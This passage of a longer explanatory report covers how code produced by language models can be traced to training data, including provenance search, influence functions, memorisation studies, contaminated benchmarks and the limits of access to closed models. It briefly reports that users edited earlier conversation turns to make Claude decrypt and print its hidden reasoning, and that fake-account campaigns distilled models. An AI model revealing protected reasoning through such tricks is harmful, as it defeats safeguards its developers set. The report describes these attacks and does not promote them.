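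A model can also combine the general pattern with a variable name from the prompt that no program in the training data used in such a loop. The search then finds only fragments, even though the model learned the pattern from the same programs as before. So matches for common code don't identify a particular author, and a missing match doesn't prove that the code is original.

Longer and more unusual passages are better evidence of copying. If a model reproduces 30 lines with the same spelling mistake in a comment, coincidence is very unlikely. Even then, the passage may exist in hundreds of copied repositories, and the search doesn't show which copies influenced the model during training.

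### Searching for similar code

Programmers often rename variables when they reuse code, and models do the same to fit a prompt. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2026) describes a search system that tolerates such changes. Part of the system is *Winnowing*, a method that universities use to detect plagiarism. Winnowing removes spaces and comments, converts every run of five characters into a number called a *hash*, and keeps the smallest hash in every run of four. These hashes are the program's *fingerprints*, and any two programs that share eight characters in a row share at least one fingerprint.

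The similarity of two programs with fingerprint sets $A$ and $B$ is

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If one program has 40 fingerprints, the other has 50 and they share 30, their similarity is 30/60, or 0.5. Renaming a variable changes only the fingerprints around its name, whereas an exact match ends at every renamed word.

Winnowing takes longer as the collection grows, so the new system first narrows the search to 100 programs. A model with 300 million weights turns each program into a list of 1,024 numbers, and the system picks the 100 whose lists are most similar to the generated code's list. Winnowing then ranks them.

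To test the system, Gurioli and colleagues cut fragments from a collection of 100,000 pieces of code and measured how high it ranked the original. A search scores 1 if the original comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, 1/3 if it comes third, and so on. The table gives the averages as percentages:

| Length of fragment | New system | Winnowing alone | OLMoTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 tokens | 10.5 | 20.4 | 26.1 |
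| 30 tokens | 68.9 | 68.3 | 39.2 |
| 60 tokens | 89.6 | 84.2 | 44.3 |
| 480 tokens | 99.3 | 97.8 | 67.3 |

No method could reliably find the source of a seven-token fragment, which covers about a line and a half. At 60 tokens, or six to seven lines, the new system usually ranked the original first. The comparison with OLMoTrace is somewhat unfair, because all the fragments OLMoTrace received had gone through the renaming step, while half of those given to the other two methods were unchanged.

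In this test, every fragment had one true source in the collection. Code from a model may have many partial sources or none, and the researchers didn't test any such code. They say many of the system's wrong results were still highly similar to the fragment, but a language model that rated this similarity from 1 to 5 gave an average of only 2.63 for the longest fragments and lower averages for shorter ones.

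The collection comes from Software Heritage, a public archive of source code. Each file has a permanent identifier, a repository name, commit dates and any licences that a scanner detected, so a developer who finds a convincing match can look up its authors and licence terms. But Gurioli and colleagues say that their system doesn't measure memorisation or show that memorisation caused a similarity.

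### Estimating a document's influence

The direct way to test for a cause is to train the model again without the document. If $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $f$ for the probability that it writes `torch.svd`, the effect of removing document $z$ is $f(\theta_{-z}) - f(\theta)$. Nobody can afford to retrain a large model for each of billions of documents. *Influence functions* instead estimate how $f$ would change if training counted the document slightly more, with a weight of $1 + \varepsilon$ instead of 1:

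$$\left.\frac{\partial f(\theta_\varepsilon)}{\partial \varepsilon}\right|_{\varepsilon = 0} = -\,\nabla f(\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z, \theta)$$

Here $\nabla L(z, \theta)$, the *gradient*, lists how the model's error on the document changes with each weight, and $\nabla f(\theta)$ does the same for the probability. The matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of the total training error, which measure how quickly that error grows as the weights move away from $\theta$. The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the error. Removing the document corresponds to $\varepsilon = -1$, which reverses the sign.

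The earlier example, in which 200 programs continue with `svd` and 100 with `linalg.svd`, is simple enough to calculate. Suppose the model has a single weight $p$, the probability of `svd`, which training sets to 2/3. The total error is $-200 \log p - 100 \log(1-p)$, and its second derivative is

$$H = \frac{200}{p^2} + \frac{100}{(1-p)^2} = 450 + 900 = 1350$$

For one program with `svd`, the gradient of the error is $-1/p = -1.5$, so its influence on $p$ is $1.5/1350$, or about 0.0011. Retraining without that program lowers $p$ to 199/299, a drop of about the same size.

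None of the 200 programs alone caused the model to prefer the old name. Someone would have to remove 101 of them before the new name became more likely. The individual influences of all 200 programs add up to 0.22, but removing all of them would lower the old name's probability by 0.67, to zero. Matlin and colleagues note that in real models, too, the scores of single documents don't add up to the effect of a group.

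For a model with 3 billion weights, $H$ has $9 \times 10^{18}$ entries, and each training document needs its own gradient of 3 billion numbers. Researchers therefore use approximations, but Liu and colleagues still considered influence functions intractable for trillions of tokens. The methods also require more access than a text search does. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) lists the weights, the model's design, the training settings and the training data as requirements. Without the weights, the researchers could approximate the scores using a substitute model of the same general design, trained on the same data, but substitutes of a different design failed.

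The study also found that scores from untrained models contained useful information. This reduces the computation the method needs, but it suggests that the scores partly measure how similar two examples are, regardless of what the model has learned.

Removing training data with high influence scores doesn't always have the expected effect. Matlin and colleagues describe an experiment by Coalson and others on a small model that sometimes wrote toxic text. Removing the most influential tenth of the documents reduced toxicity by at most 10 per cent. Removing half of the documents reduced it by 33 per cent but made the model clearly worse at predicting ordinary text. The document scores combined the influence of toxic passages with that of common words and stray tokens in harmless passages. Analysing single tokens worked much better.

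For factual knowledge, researchers call this task *fact tracing*. *TRAK* (2023) defines it as identifying the training examples that cause a model to generate a given fact. In the paper's test, researchers train a model on a known set of texts, then examine only the facts it gets right. An example can influence the output without stating the fact. According to Matlin and colleagues, the model may learn from such examples which kinds of names and relations usually go together. Similarly, programs that call other functions in `torch.linalg` could help a model write `torch.linalg.svd`.

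### Sources that a model cites

A link that a model supplies with its code doesn't record what happened in training, whether the model found the link through a web search or generated it from its weights. Gurioli and colleagues cite a study by Bifolco and others in which up to 48 per cent of the links Gemini gave with its code were unrelated to that code.

After a model has answered, separate tools can look for a document that supports the answer. To measure how well this works, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (*DataDignity*, 2026) trained nine open-weight models on 3,537 encyclopedia articles they had invented and asked questions that only these articles could answer. They also wrote decoys that kept an article's topic and much of its wording but left out or changed the relevant facts.

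The best of eleven search methods had a true source among its first ten results for 37.3 per cent of questions, averaged over plain and reworded versions. A tool that the researchers trained to reject decoys reached 52.2 per cent. Because the facts were invented, the models could have learned them only from the supporting articles. But a fact about PyTorch usually appears in many documents, so even a perfect tool of this kind would find documents that support an answer without identifying which ones led the model to give it.

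### What code models memorise

To test memorisation, researchers typically give a model the beginning of a passage from its training text and check whether it reproduces the rest. *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code* (2023) reports that code models memorised less than models trained on ordinary language, and that larger models memorised more.

Catal, Rani and Gall (2025), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation*, studied which passages are most at risk. They continued training six existing models, with 1.3 to 13 billion weights, on 25 Python repositories newer than any of the models. They then took 3,000 passages of 100 tokens, gave the models the first half of each and allowed five attempts at the second. Passages that a model could complete before this training didn't count.

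Frequent passages were more likely to be memorised, with odds ratios of 3.2 and 8.9 in two analyses, where 1 means no effect. Complex passages, which are hard to compress, were less likely to be memorised, with odds ratios of 0.60 and 0.38. Licence texts had by far the highest memorisation rate, which makes sense because projects copy them word for word, but only about 21 of the 3,000 passages were licence texts, so the rate is uncertain.

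Catal and colleagues also repeated the training with *differential privacy*, which limits the effect of each example and adds random noise. Even the weakest setting reduced memorisation of licence texts by about 70 per cent without significantly changing the models' HumanEval scores.

Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) argue in *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* that models assemble memorised text from similar passages as well as from exact repeats. If so, removing exact duplicates from the training text may not stop a model from memorising a function, because slightly different versions of it remain.

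### Same behaviour, different text

A model may also reproduce what a function does without copying its text. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026) calls this *functional memorisation*. In one example, OLMo 3 was trained on a function with fixed values for particular cities. It then wrote a function with a completely different structure that gave the same results for 80 per cent of the test inputs.

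The researchers compared each model with an earlier or less trained version of itself that hadn't yet gone through the relevant stage of training. Both versions received the first line of a function and some of the code before it. An AI agent then generated ten inputs, ran the original function and both continuations, and compared everything they did, including error messages and changes to files. A function counted as functionally memorised if it met three conditions:

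- The trained model's version behaved like the original for at least 80 per cent of the inputs.
- The text of the two was not very similar.
- The comparison model's version behaved differently from the original.

The researchers used another model to select functions with meaningful logic, then sampled up to 5,000 of them from each dataset. Across four models and five programming languages, 0.3 to 3.4 per cent were functionally memorised, and 0.3 to 1.0 per cent were memorised nearly word for word. For the 32-billion-weight OLMo 3, comparing texts would have missed 92.2 per cent of the functions that the behaviour tests flagged. Of the functions with similar text, 66.9 per cent did not behave the same.

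Meeus and colleagues then counted similar functions in the training data. These are the averages for Python and the larger OLMo 3:

| The model's version of the function | Copies with similar text | Versions with similar meaning but different text |
|---|---|---|
| Has similar text to the original | 4.76 | 54.66 |
| Behaves the same but has different text | 0.89 | 83.17 |
| Neither | 0.22 | 13.78 |

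The model was more likely to copy text that was repeated in its training data, and more likely to reproduce the behaviour of code that appeared there in many differently written versions. Because there were 83 related versions on average, it would often be impossible to identify one function as the source, even when the model would not have generated the code without training on the dataset as a whole.

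The comparison is imperfect because the trained models had also seen other new data, which may have made them better programmers. Some of the apparent memorisation may therefore be ordinary skill. The team tried to limit this by withholding descriptions of what each function should do. The rates come from prompts taken from the training data, so they don't measure how often memorised code appears in everyday use.

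### Memorised tests

Memorisation can also make a model seem more capable than it is. If a model has seen a test's solutions in training, a high score may reflect recall. Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, looked for signs of this in eight open code models and 19 sets of test problems, without access to the training text. They define the *memorisation advantage* as

$$ma(M, x, y) = |\,p_\theta(y \mid x) - p_\theta(y \mid x')\,|$$

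This is the difference between the probability that model $M$ gives the right output $y$ for a familiar input $x$ and for a similar but unseen input $x'$. To measure it, they reworded each problem or renamed its variables in five increasingly strong steps and recorded the largest drop in performance between one step and the next.

StarCoder scored about 0.8 on the APPS programming problems, far above the other models, which suggests that it had memorised some of the problems. All eight models scored below 0.1 on CVEFixes, a collection of security flaws and their fixes, although researchers had often suspected that it had leaked into training data.

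Djiré and colleagues acknowledge that a high score doesn't prove memorisation, because a model that understands the problem poorly may also fail when the wording changes. A low score doesn't rule out memorisation either, because a model trained on many variants of a problem may still solve it after small changes.

Copied answers are clearer evidence. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real faults in open-source programs, and companies widely used it to report progress. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it would stop relying on the benchmark. For some tasks, all the leading models it tested could reproduce the original programmer's fix or specific details of the problem description word for word. Unlike a common loop, such details are hard to guess, so OpenAI concluded that the models had seen at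 least some of the problems and solutions in training.

Memorisation was one reason, and faulty tests were another. OpenAI examined 27.6 per cent of the tasks, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4 per cent of these had tests that rejected correct solutions. It recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, and later reported that the best score on its public part had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. The scores alone don't show how much of the rise came from better programming.

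### Licences and attribution

Many open licences allow people to reuse code only if they name the author or publish their own work under similar terms. A developer who gets such code from a model doesn't know whether these terms apply. *Studying Memorization of Large Language Models Using Answers to Stack Overflow Questions* (Caspari, Trautsch and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to Stack Overflow questions with the site's accepted answers and with other text on the internet. Only some of the questions were in the models' training data.

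Many of the generated answers were partly "collages of memorized content", whether or not the model had seen the question. For the unseen questions, the overlapping text must have come from elsewhere or been common enough to arise independently. An overlap with a Stack Overflow answer therefore doesn't prove that the model learned from that answer. Caspari and colleagues judged many of the shared snippets too common for copyright to protect. They also found clear evidence of some copyright violations and expect more when people use models on a large scale.

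US courts are considering a related question in *Doe v. GitHub*, in which programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over the coding tools Copilot and Codex. They argued that the companies had removed copyright information from the programmers' code, which the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act restricts. In 2024, the trial judge dismissed these claims because the programmers hadn't shown that the tools' output was identical to their work, but then allowed them to appeal (Sinatra, 2024, *How A 9th Circ. Identicality Ruling Could Affect AI Cos*).

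The appeal court heard the case on 11 February 2026. *Developers asking to revive US copyright claim against AI companies* (Miller and Robertson, 2026) describes the judges as sceptical of the programmers' arguments. In late May, *Doe 1 v. Github*, a page tracking the case on the site ChatGPT Is Eating the World, still listed no decision.

If the appeal court keeps the requirement that copies be identical, exact matches will be important evidence in claims under this part of the law. Most functional memorisation would probably not qualify, because the text differs. Other copyright claims follow different rules, so the decision won't settle every dispute about generated code.

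### What a list of training data can't show

Even a complete list of the training text wouldn't reveal everything a model can do. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) that the Chinese company Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data to limit misuse. It reported that the model still scored 81 per cent on a hacking test, compared with 90.5 per cent without the removal and 33 per cent for its predecessor.

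Someone who checked the training data and found no material on cyberattacks might have expected a much lower score. The filter may have missed some of that material, but a model can probably also learn much of what the test requires, such as how networks work and how to find faults in code, from material on ordinary programming.

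## What more is hidden when the model is closed?

Researchers who have a model's weights and training text still struggle to locate a fact or trace it to a document. If a model is *closed*, meaning outsiders can use it only through a product or an online interface (API) run by the company, they can't even try most of the methods. Secrecy can also prevent anyone from repeating a test on the same model a year later. Publishing the weights wouldn't make the model's knowledge readable, because they would still contain no entry for `torch.svd`.

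### Four levels of access

Each level in this table includes the methods in the rows above it:

| What outsiders get | Methods they can use | What they could find out about `torch.svd` |
|---|---|---|
| Text answers only | Questions, code completions, knowledge crawling | How often the model writes the old name on chosen prompts, and whether it can name the replacement |
| Text with token probabilities | Direct comparison of likely next tokens | How close `linalg` came to `svd` at one point in `svd_basis`, from a single request |
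| Weights | Causal tracing, sparse autoencoders, classifiers that read activations, model editing | Which layers and features affect the choice, and what else changes after an edit |
| Weights, training data and training code | Text search, influence estimates, retraining without chosen documents | How many training programs used each name, how old they were, and whether a small model trained without them writes something else |

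Gekhman and colleagues needed a model's activations to find correct answers that it almost never wrote, so nobody outside the company that owns a closed model could repeat the experiment on it. Hohensinner and colleagues point out that researchers need full disclosure of both the weights and the sources to find where a model stores knowledge from a particular source.

### What token probabilities add

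Suppose a model gives `svd` a probability of two-thirds after `torch.` and `linalg` a probability of one-third. An API that returns token probabilities, which developers call *logprobs*, shows both numbers after one request. When Google introduced the feature for its Gemini models, Dong (2025) explained in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* that it gave scores for the chosen token and its top alternatives.

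With text alone, a developer has to generate the line many times and count. If the true probability is $p$, the standard error of the estimate after $n$ completions is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For $p = 2/3$ and 100 completions, this is about 0.047, so the developer would usually see the old name in 57 to 76 of them. Rare mistakes are harder to catch. If the model writes the old name 1 per cent of the time, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of the 100 completions will contain it.

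Sampling is cheap for one function but not for a whole library. Generating 100 completions of 1,200 output tokens each for all of LibEvoBench's roughly 124,000 questions would produce about 15 billion tokens. That would cost about $150,000 at GPT-6.1 Sol's launch price of $10 per million output tokens, given in OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026).

The largest companies have mostly stopped providing these probabilities for their strongest models. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must not request token probabilities when a model reasons before answering. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason, because they have no setting to turn it off. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have such a setting, which implies that they can still return the probabilities when reasoning is off. But the model may choose a different function when it can reason, so a test without reasoning may not show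 what it would normally choose.

Anthropic lets developers call its Claude models with software written for OpenAI's API, and its *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists the limits. The service ignores requests for token probabilities and always leaves that part of the response empty. It also ignores the *seed*, a number meant to make random choices repeatable, and returns only one completion per request.

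J_Kvt reported on Google's developer forum that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned no token probabilities, although Gemini 2.5 Flash still did (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*). The reply was that this was working as intended for all 3.x models. Users in another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, reported that the feature had worked on preview models until it started producing an error, and one said it had just stopped working on Gemini 2.5 too. In September 2026, Google limited the 2.5 models to people who had actively used them before (Google, 2026), so new users can't switch to them.

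Reasoning also changes what a token probability means. A reasoning model first writes a text $r$ and then answers, so its overall probability of writing the old name is an average over all the texts it might have written:

$$P(\texttt{svd} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_r P(r \mid \text{prompt})\; P(\texttt{svd} \mid \text{prompt}, r)$$

One request could reveal only the last factor, and only for the reasoning text the model wrote in that run. If that text already named `torch.linalg.svd` as the function to use, the old name would look almost impossible, even if half of the other possible reasoning texts would have led to it. A developer would still need many runs to estimate the total.

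### Reasoning that the developer can't read

None of the three companies returns the reasoning itself. Anthropic's *Thinking* describes an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which developers send back unchanged in later requests, and an optional readable summary. A different model writes the summary. On recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, developers get it only if they ask. On several models, trying to make Claude repeat its reasoning in the answer may lead to a refusal.

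OpenAI also offers a summary of the model's reasoning on request, according to its guide *Reasoning models*, written for the earlier GPT-5.5. The company reports how many reasoning tokens the model used and charges for them. In one of the guide's examples, 1,024 of 1,186 output tokens were reasoning, so the developer could read at most about 14 per cent of the model's output. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a similar arrangement for Gemini, with an encrypted signature and an optional summary.

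For a question about `torch.svd`, the full reasoning might show whether the model considered both the old and new names or picked the old one without considering an alternative. A summary may leave this out. OpenAI's guide includes a summary of a model's reasoning about the capital of France, which contains only the remarks that the answer is well known and that a hint of Paris's charm might be nice. The full reasoning wouldn't identify a source either, because the model has no record of one.

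### Changes behind the same name

Anyone can still read PyTorch's documentation for old releases, but a closed model becomes unavailable to outsiders when the company stops serving it. Google lists Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro Preview as shut down. Outsiders can still read saved answers from these models, but they can't ask new questions.

The model behind a name can also change. Google's "stable" models "usually don't change", but a name such as `gemini-flash-latest` switches to a new model with each release. Google promises two weeks' notice by email before each switch.

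OpenAI has a similar name, `chat-latest`, which refers to whichever model ChatGPT currently uses. OpenAI introduced it in the API in May 2026 and announced new versions in June, August and October. The announcements give the date and a link but don't describe what changed. OpenAI recommends other models for finished products, so a developer who follows its advice avoids these changes.

A more specific name doesn't guarantee identical behaviour. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a fault in how both models processed images. It kept their names and advised developers who used images to repeat their tests. OpenAI announced this fix, which had no obvious bearing on code, but it shows that changes to the software around a model can change its answers.

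Some OpenAI model names include a date, such as `gpt-image-2-2026-04-21`. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the default version of GPT-6 Astra as `gpt-6-astra`, without a date, so the name alone wouldn't reveal an update. The same page gives a knowledge cutoff of 30 April 2026. PyTorch 2.15 came out six months later, so a developer can at least tell that the model needs to look up anything new in that release.

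The same request can even work for one customer and fail for another. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* announced that the API would return an error if a developer sent back an encrypted piece of reasoning after editing the messages that came before it. For Claude Fable 5.1, the rule applies only to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026. Developers who haven't read the notice may therefore disagree about whether the same program works.

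Other processing is harder to see. Hohensinner and colleagues mention steps that may change a prompt before it reaches the model, and filters that may change the answer afterwards. Some products pass certain requests to another model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes that a leading benchmark scored two closed models, Fable 5 and Sol, as complete products with such fallbacks. If a product outputs `torch.svd`, the developer can't always tell which model's weights produced it.

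### Detecting a change from outside

A developer can check whether a closed model has changed by saving its answers and repeating the same prompts later. Suppose the model used the old name in 130 of 200 completions of `svd_basis` in June and in 96 of 200 in October. The difference is 17 percentage points, or about 3.4 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in a thousand comparisons. A fall from 130 to 120 would be only about one standard error, which chance could easily explain. Even with the larger difference, the developer couldn't tell whether the company had replaced the weights, stored them less precisely or added new instructions to every prompt.

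Researchers have better tests for open-weight models, because they can run the original weights and compare the answers with those from a commercial service. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* summarises a 2025 study by Gao and others, a different team from the one that built sparse Python models. They tested 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models, using about ten samples per prompt, and found that 11 gave answers with a different distribution from Meta's own weights. Less precise weights or different settings can also alter the answers, so those services did not necessarily use another model in secret.

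Another method from the same summary, LLMmap, identified with more than 95 per cent accuracy which of 42 known model versions was behind an API. It can confirm that a service is using a familiar model, but identifying an update that the researchers have never seen is harder. A third study found that statistical tests on text failed about half the time to detect *quantisation*, the rounding of weights to save memory and computation. Missing it could matter because Allen-Zhu and Li found that heavy rounding can erase facts.

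Outsiders have no original copy of a closed model to compare it with. They can detect that an answer has changed since the last test, but not that the model has differed from its description from the start.

### Estimating a model's size from what it knows

Companies don't usually disclose how many weights their closed models have. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (April 2026) tries to estimate the number from the models' answers to obscure factual questions. Its author, Bojie Li of Pine AI, got the idea from a question he regularly asked new models about Hackergame, a computer security contest at his university. In May 2024, GPT-4o's answer was right that the contest existed, but the challenge names it gave were made up. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed 19 real challenges from the 2023 contest.

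A model can't work out such names by reasoning, so it has to store them. It also has to store the exact year in which an institution was founded. Even if the range is narrowed to 1500–2025, there are about 500 possible years, and specifying one takes about 9 bits. If a set of facts contains $I$ bits and a model can hold at most $b$ bits per weight, the model needs at least $I/b$ weights.

This bound is far too low to help when applied directly to the test. At 9 bits per answer and 2 bits per weight, 1,400 answers would fit into about 6,300 weights. The estimates instead assume that the questions are a sample of everything a model knows, and they rely on a comparison with models of known size.

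Li wrote 1,400 questions in seven groups of increasing obscurity, and 1,311 were left after he removed ambiguous ones. Some ask for founding years. Others give the name of a computer scientist and ask for the person's field and one piece of evidence, such as a paper or a co-author. He put the questions to 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion weights and fitted a line:

$$\text{share of right answers} \approx \alpha + \beta \log N$$

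Li estimates the number of weights in a closed model, $N$, by measuring the model's share of right answers and reading $N$ off the line that relates the two. For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of weights predicted the score better than the number used for each token.

The line explains 91 per cent of the variation in the scores, which is a good fit over such a wide range. Individual estimates are much less certain. Li left out each known model in turn and estimated its size from the others. The typical estimate was wrong by a factor of about 1.5, and 14 per cent were wrong by a factor of more than 3. The 90 per cent range for a new model extends about threefold in each direction, so an estimate of 1 trillion weights has a range of roughly 330 billion to 3 trillion.

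Li acknowledges that this is less precise than the usual method, which estimates size from a model's speed and price and is uncertain by at least a factor of two. The two methods use different evidence, so each can be used to check the other. He also found that the estimates for individual models changed with the scoring rules. Models that refuse many questions score lower, sometimes by tens of percentage points, so their estimates are only lower bounds.

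Li removed questions that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right. This removes some badly written questions but also evidence against the expected order, so the fit probably looks better than it would on a random set of obscure facts. The method also assumes that closed models learn facts from training about as efficiently as open-weight ones, but that efficiency depends on how often a model sees each fact.

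Li addresses part of this by arguing that efficiency has hardly changed over time. Small models have quickly improved on reasoning tests, but among 100 open-weight models with known release dates, newer ones didn't recall significantly more obscure facts than older ones of the same size. This supports using one line for different generations of models, though it can't show that closed models fall on it.

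Wrong answers are informative too, because two independently trained models will often answer the same questions correctly but are less likely to give the same wrong founding year for an obscure sports club. Li uses agreement on wrong answers, and overlap in the rare facts that models get right, to judge whether a newer model shares weights with an older one or whether the company trained it from scratch. A developer could use this comparison to decide whether old tests are still useful for assessing a new version.

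Neither test reveals much about knowledge of PyTorch, because even a small model has ample room for the facts about one library.

### Weights without the training data

A developer who downloads a model's weights avoids unannounced changes and can repeat a test on the same model years later. Researchers can also trace, edit and take apart what is inside the model. They don't have to give up much capability to do this. On 1 September 2026, Mozilla found that closed models held the top four places in one widely used index and open-weight models held the next four.

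Even open models can be hard to inspect because of their size. Kimi K2, an open-weight model from Moonshot, has 1 trillion weights, which would take up 2 terabytes at 16 bits each. In a 2026 survey of 1,411 developers by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 27 per cent named the cost of computing as a challenge with open models. Researchers have tried most inspection methods only on much smaller models.

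The file doesn't include the training text, and few companies publish it separately. Mozilla reviewed sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none came with the "data recipe" required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software. This requirement comes from the initiative's separate 2024 definition for AI. Developers must provide enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, but they don't have to publish every document. The ten points that Mozilla prints beside its finding come from the older software definition, which doesn't mention training data.

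People often use "open source" more loosely. *The Open-Source Advantage in Large Language Models (LLMs)*, by Manchanda, Boettcher and colleagues (2024), applies the term to Meta's Llama 3 and Mistral's Mixtral, whose makers released the weights but not the training data. Elsewhere, it classes releases that withhold the data as "hybrid". A developer who wants to trace code to its source therefore has to check what a release contains rather than rely on the label.

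Some models are fully open. Mozilla's report mentions a Swiss consortium that released a model's weights, data and training code, and OLMo is also fully open. A researcher could count the OLMo training documents that contain `torch.svd(` and those that contain `torch.linalg.svd(`, look up the dates of the programs, and train a small model without the older ones. OLMoTrace already finds exact matches between a model's output and its training data.

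That would be the best available evidence about why OLMo prefers one name, but the results wouldn't reliably apply to a closed model, which was trained on different data in unknown proportions.

### What the law makes companies disclose

Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. California's Training Data Transparency Act (AB 2013) has applied since 1 January 2026. According to Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, the law requires a "high-level summary" in twelve categories, including the types of data, the presence of personal or copyrighted material, how the company acquired and cleaned the data, and whether it used synthetic data.

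The summaries so far are too general to help trace a fact. OpenAI's summary lists public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers. PyTorch's documentation and a forgotten blog post about `torch.svd` would both count as public internet sources. Copyright holders can't use the summary to find out whether the company used a particular work, either. Orr also cites Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which ranks companies by how much they disclose. In its December 2025 edition, training data was among the least transparent areas, especially how companies acquire it.

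Orr mainly objects that a more detailed list of contents still wouldn't explain how and why a company chose them. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI run their own *crawlers*, programs that collect web pages, and outsiders don't know how these find and prioritise pages. Research on other crawlers suggests that such choices can favour older, well-linked pages from English-language institutions. For code, favouring older, well-linked pages could mean collecting more tutorials that use `torch.svd`. Orr adds that companies usually write dataset descriptions afterwards, making a series of improvised decisions look orderly.

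This is a fair criticism if the aim is to hold companies responsible for their choices. A developer trying to understand one outdated function call would learn more from a detailed list of contents, even without explanation. A count of programs by year and library version would show whether the old name was more common. Neither law requires anything that specific.

Even the existing requirement faces a legal challenge. Elon Musk's company xAI sued California, arguing that AB 2013 violates the Fifth Amendment by forcing it to reveal trade secrets and the First by compelling it to speak. A federal court ruled against xAI in March 2026, and the company appealed. Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), who filed a brief against xAI in the case, defend the law in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, comparing it to a requirement for ingredient labels and pointing out that it doesn't cover source code,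 weights or trade secrets. They argue that courts have long allowed the government to require companies to disclose basic facts about products, and warn that a win for xAI would encourage challenges to other AI transparency laws.

One of their examples supports a stronger law than the one they defend. Researchers found images of child sexual abuse in a widely used dataset, which was possible only because outsiders could inspect it. A summary in twelve categories would almost certainly not have revealed those images.

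### Why companies keep models closed

Companies have several reasons for secrecy, and some justify withholding particular kinds of information better than others do. The most obvious is competition, since a company that has spent heavily on choosing and cleaning its training data would lose part of its advantage by publishing the details. Manchanda and colleagues, who favour open models, list the usual arguments for closed ones as security, regulatory compliance and the protection of proprietary knowledge. Orr adds that copyright lawsuits have made companies less willing to discuss their data, presumably because a detailed list of what they used could help the people suing them.

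A more specific concern is *distillation*, in which someone trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one. Anthropic describes campaigns that use thousands of fake accounts to do this, and considers Claude's reasoning especially valuable to them. The company introduced the new rule about edited messages because users had been able to edit the earlier part of a conversation to make Claude decrypt and print its reasoning. It acknowledges that developers also have legitimate reasons to edit messages. Distillation is a plausible reason for withholding token probabilities too, since a new model learns more from a list of probable tokens than from the single token chosen.

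Misuse is the other main concern. Anthropic argues that a copied model can gain dangerous abilities, for example in cyberattacks or weapons development, without the original's safeguards. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* also gives safety as the reason for showing only summaries of the reasoning. Encrypting the reasoning also protects privacy, because it can contain personal information that would otherwise be visible in a shared transcript.

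These are serious arguments against publishing a frontier model's weights or full reasoning, but they are much weaker against publishing information about versions. A dated name for every version and a short description of each change would let developers know when to repeat their tests, and would be little help to someone trying to copy the model. The trade-secret argument is also weaker for broad facts about the training data, such as which releases of PyTorch's documentation it includes, than for the company's methods for filtering it.

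### Closer access for a few evaluators

Companies can also show selected outsiders more than they publish. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff members of the nonprofit METR access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

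OpenAI followed in November, making agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire that it described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Developers with an ordinary API key can read the reports but don't get the same access.

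## How can a developer check what a model says about code?

A developer can check much of what a model writes about code without seeing inside the model, because the code refers to things outside it. The developer can look up whether a package exists, compare a call with the installed function's signature, and run the program if they have the right software. These checks also work on closed models. But each catches only certain errors, and a program can pass all of them and still be wrong.

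### Four checks on one function call

Suppose a developer asks a model to modernise an old program, and the model writes this:

```
import torch
U, S, V = torch.linalg.svd(A)
B = U @ torch.diag(S) @ V.T
```

`B` should be equal to `A`. It usually isn't, because the new function returns `Vh`, and the last line treats it as `V`.

A *registry lookup* checks whether a package exists. PyPI is the public registry from which Python's installer, `pip`, downloads packages. Looking up `torch` there confirms that the package exists, but gives no information about its functions.

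A *signature check* compares the arguments in a call with those the installed version of the library accepts, usually without running the program. It would catch `some=True` or `compute_uv=False` in a call to `torch.linalg.svd`, because only the old function has those arguments. The code above would pass because its only argument is valid.

A *deprecation warning* is a message that appears when a program calls an outdated function. If the model had kept `torch.svd`, the developer might expect one. But PyTorch deprecated `torch.svd` with only a note in the documentation, although it added a warning for `torch.lstsq`. A run without warnings is therefore weak evidence that the code is up to date. Searching the program for names that the documentation marks as deprecated is more reliable. The documentation for version 2.12 lists `torch.svd` as deprecated, but the description of PyTorch's *Rewrite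 svd and linalg.svd as structured kernels (#69827)*, a change numbered higher than the one that added the note, still puts the deprecation in the future.

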